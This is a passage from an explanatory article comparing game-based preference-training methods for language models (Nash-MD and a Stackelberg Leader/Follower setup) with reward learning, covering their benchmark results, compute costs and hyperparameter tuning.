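The Leader was no better than Nash-MD, so the improvement came from the second answer. In a larger test with an eight-billion-parameter model, the Follower beat the Leader on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that approximates human preferences (45% against 35%), but did worse on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions (62% against 72%). The original model also lost accuracy when it answered in the Follower's position, possibly because the prompt was longer.

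### What training costs

Reward learning scores each sampled response once, but NLHF needs an opponent's response for every comparison. Generating from Nash-MD's blend of two policies also takes a lot of computation. Pásztor and colleagues save memory by using one network as both Leader and Follower, with a prompt that asks the Follower to improve the previous answer. Users who want the Follower's answer must wait for two generations, whereas a finished Nash policy takes no more computation to run than a reward-trained one.

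The game-based methods also have more settings to tune. In the smaller experiment, every method had three learning rates and three penalties to try. Nash-MD also had five blends, and the Stackelberg method had three ratios between the two players' learning speeds. Trying every combination would take 9 training runs for the reward-based method, 27 for Stackelberg and 45 for Nash-MD. All runs had the same number of training steps, but not necessarily the same amount of computation. The larger Stackelberg run also used a 70-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model being trained.

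Copeland scoring through majority labels avoids most of these costs, but it needs several labels for each pair.
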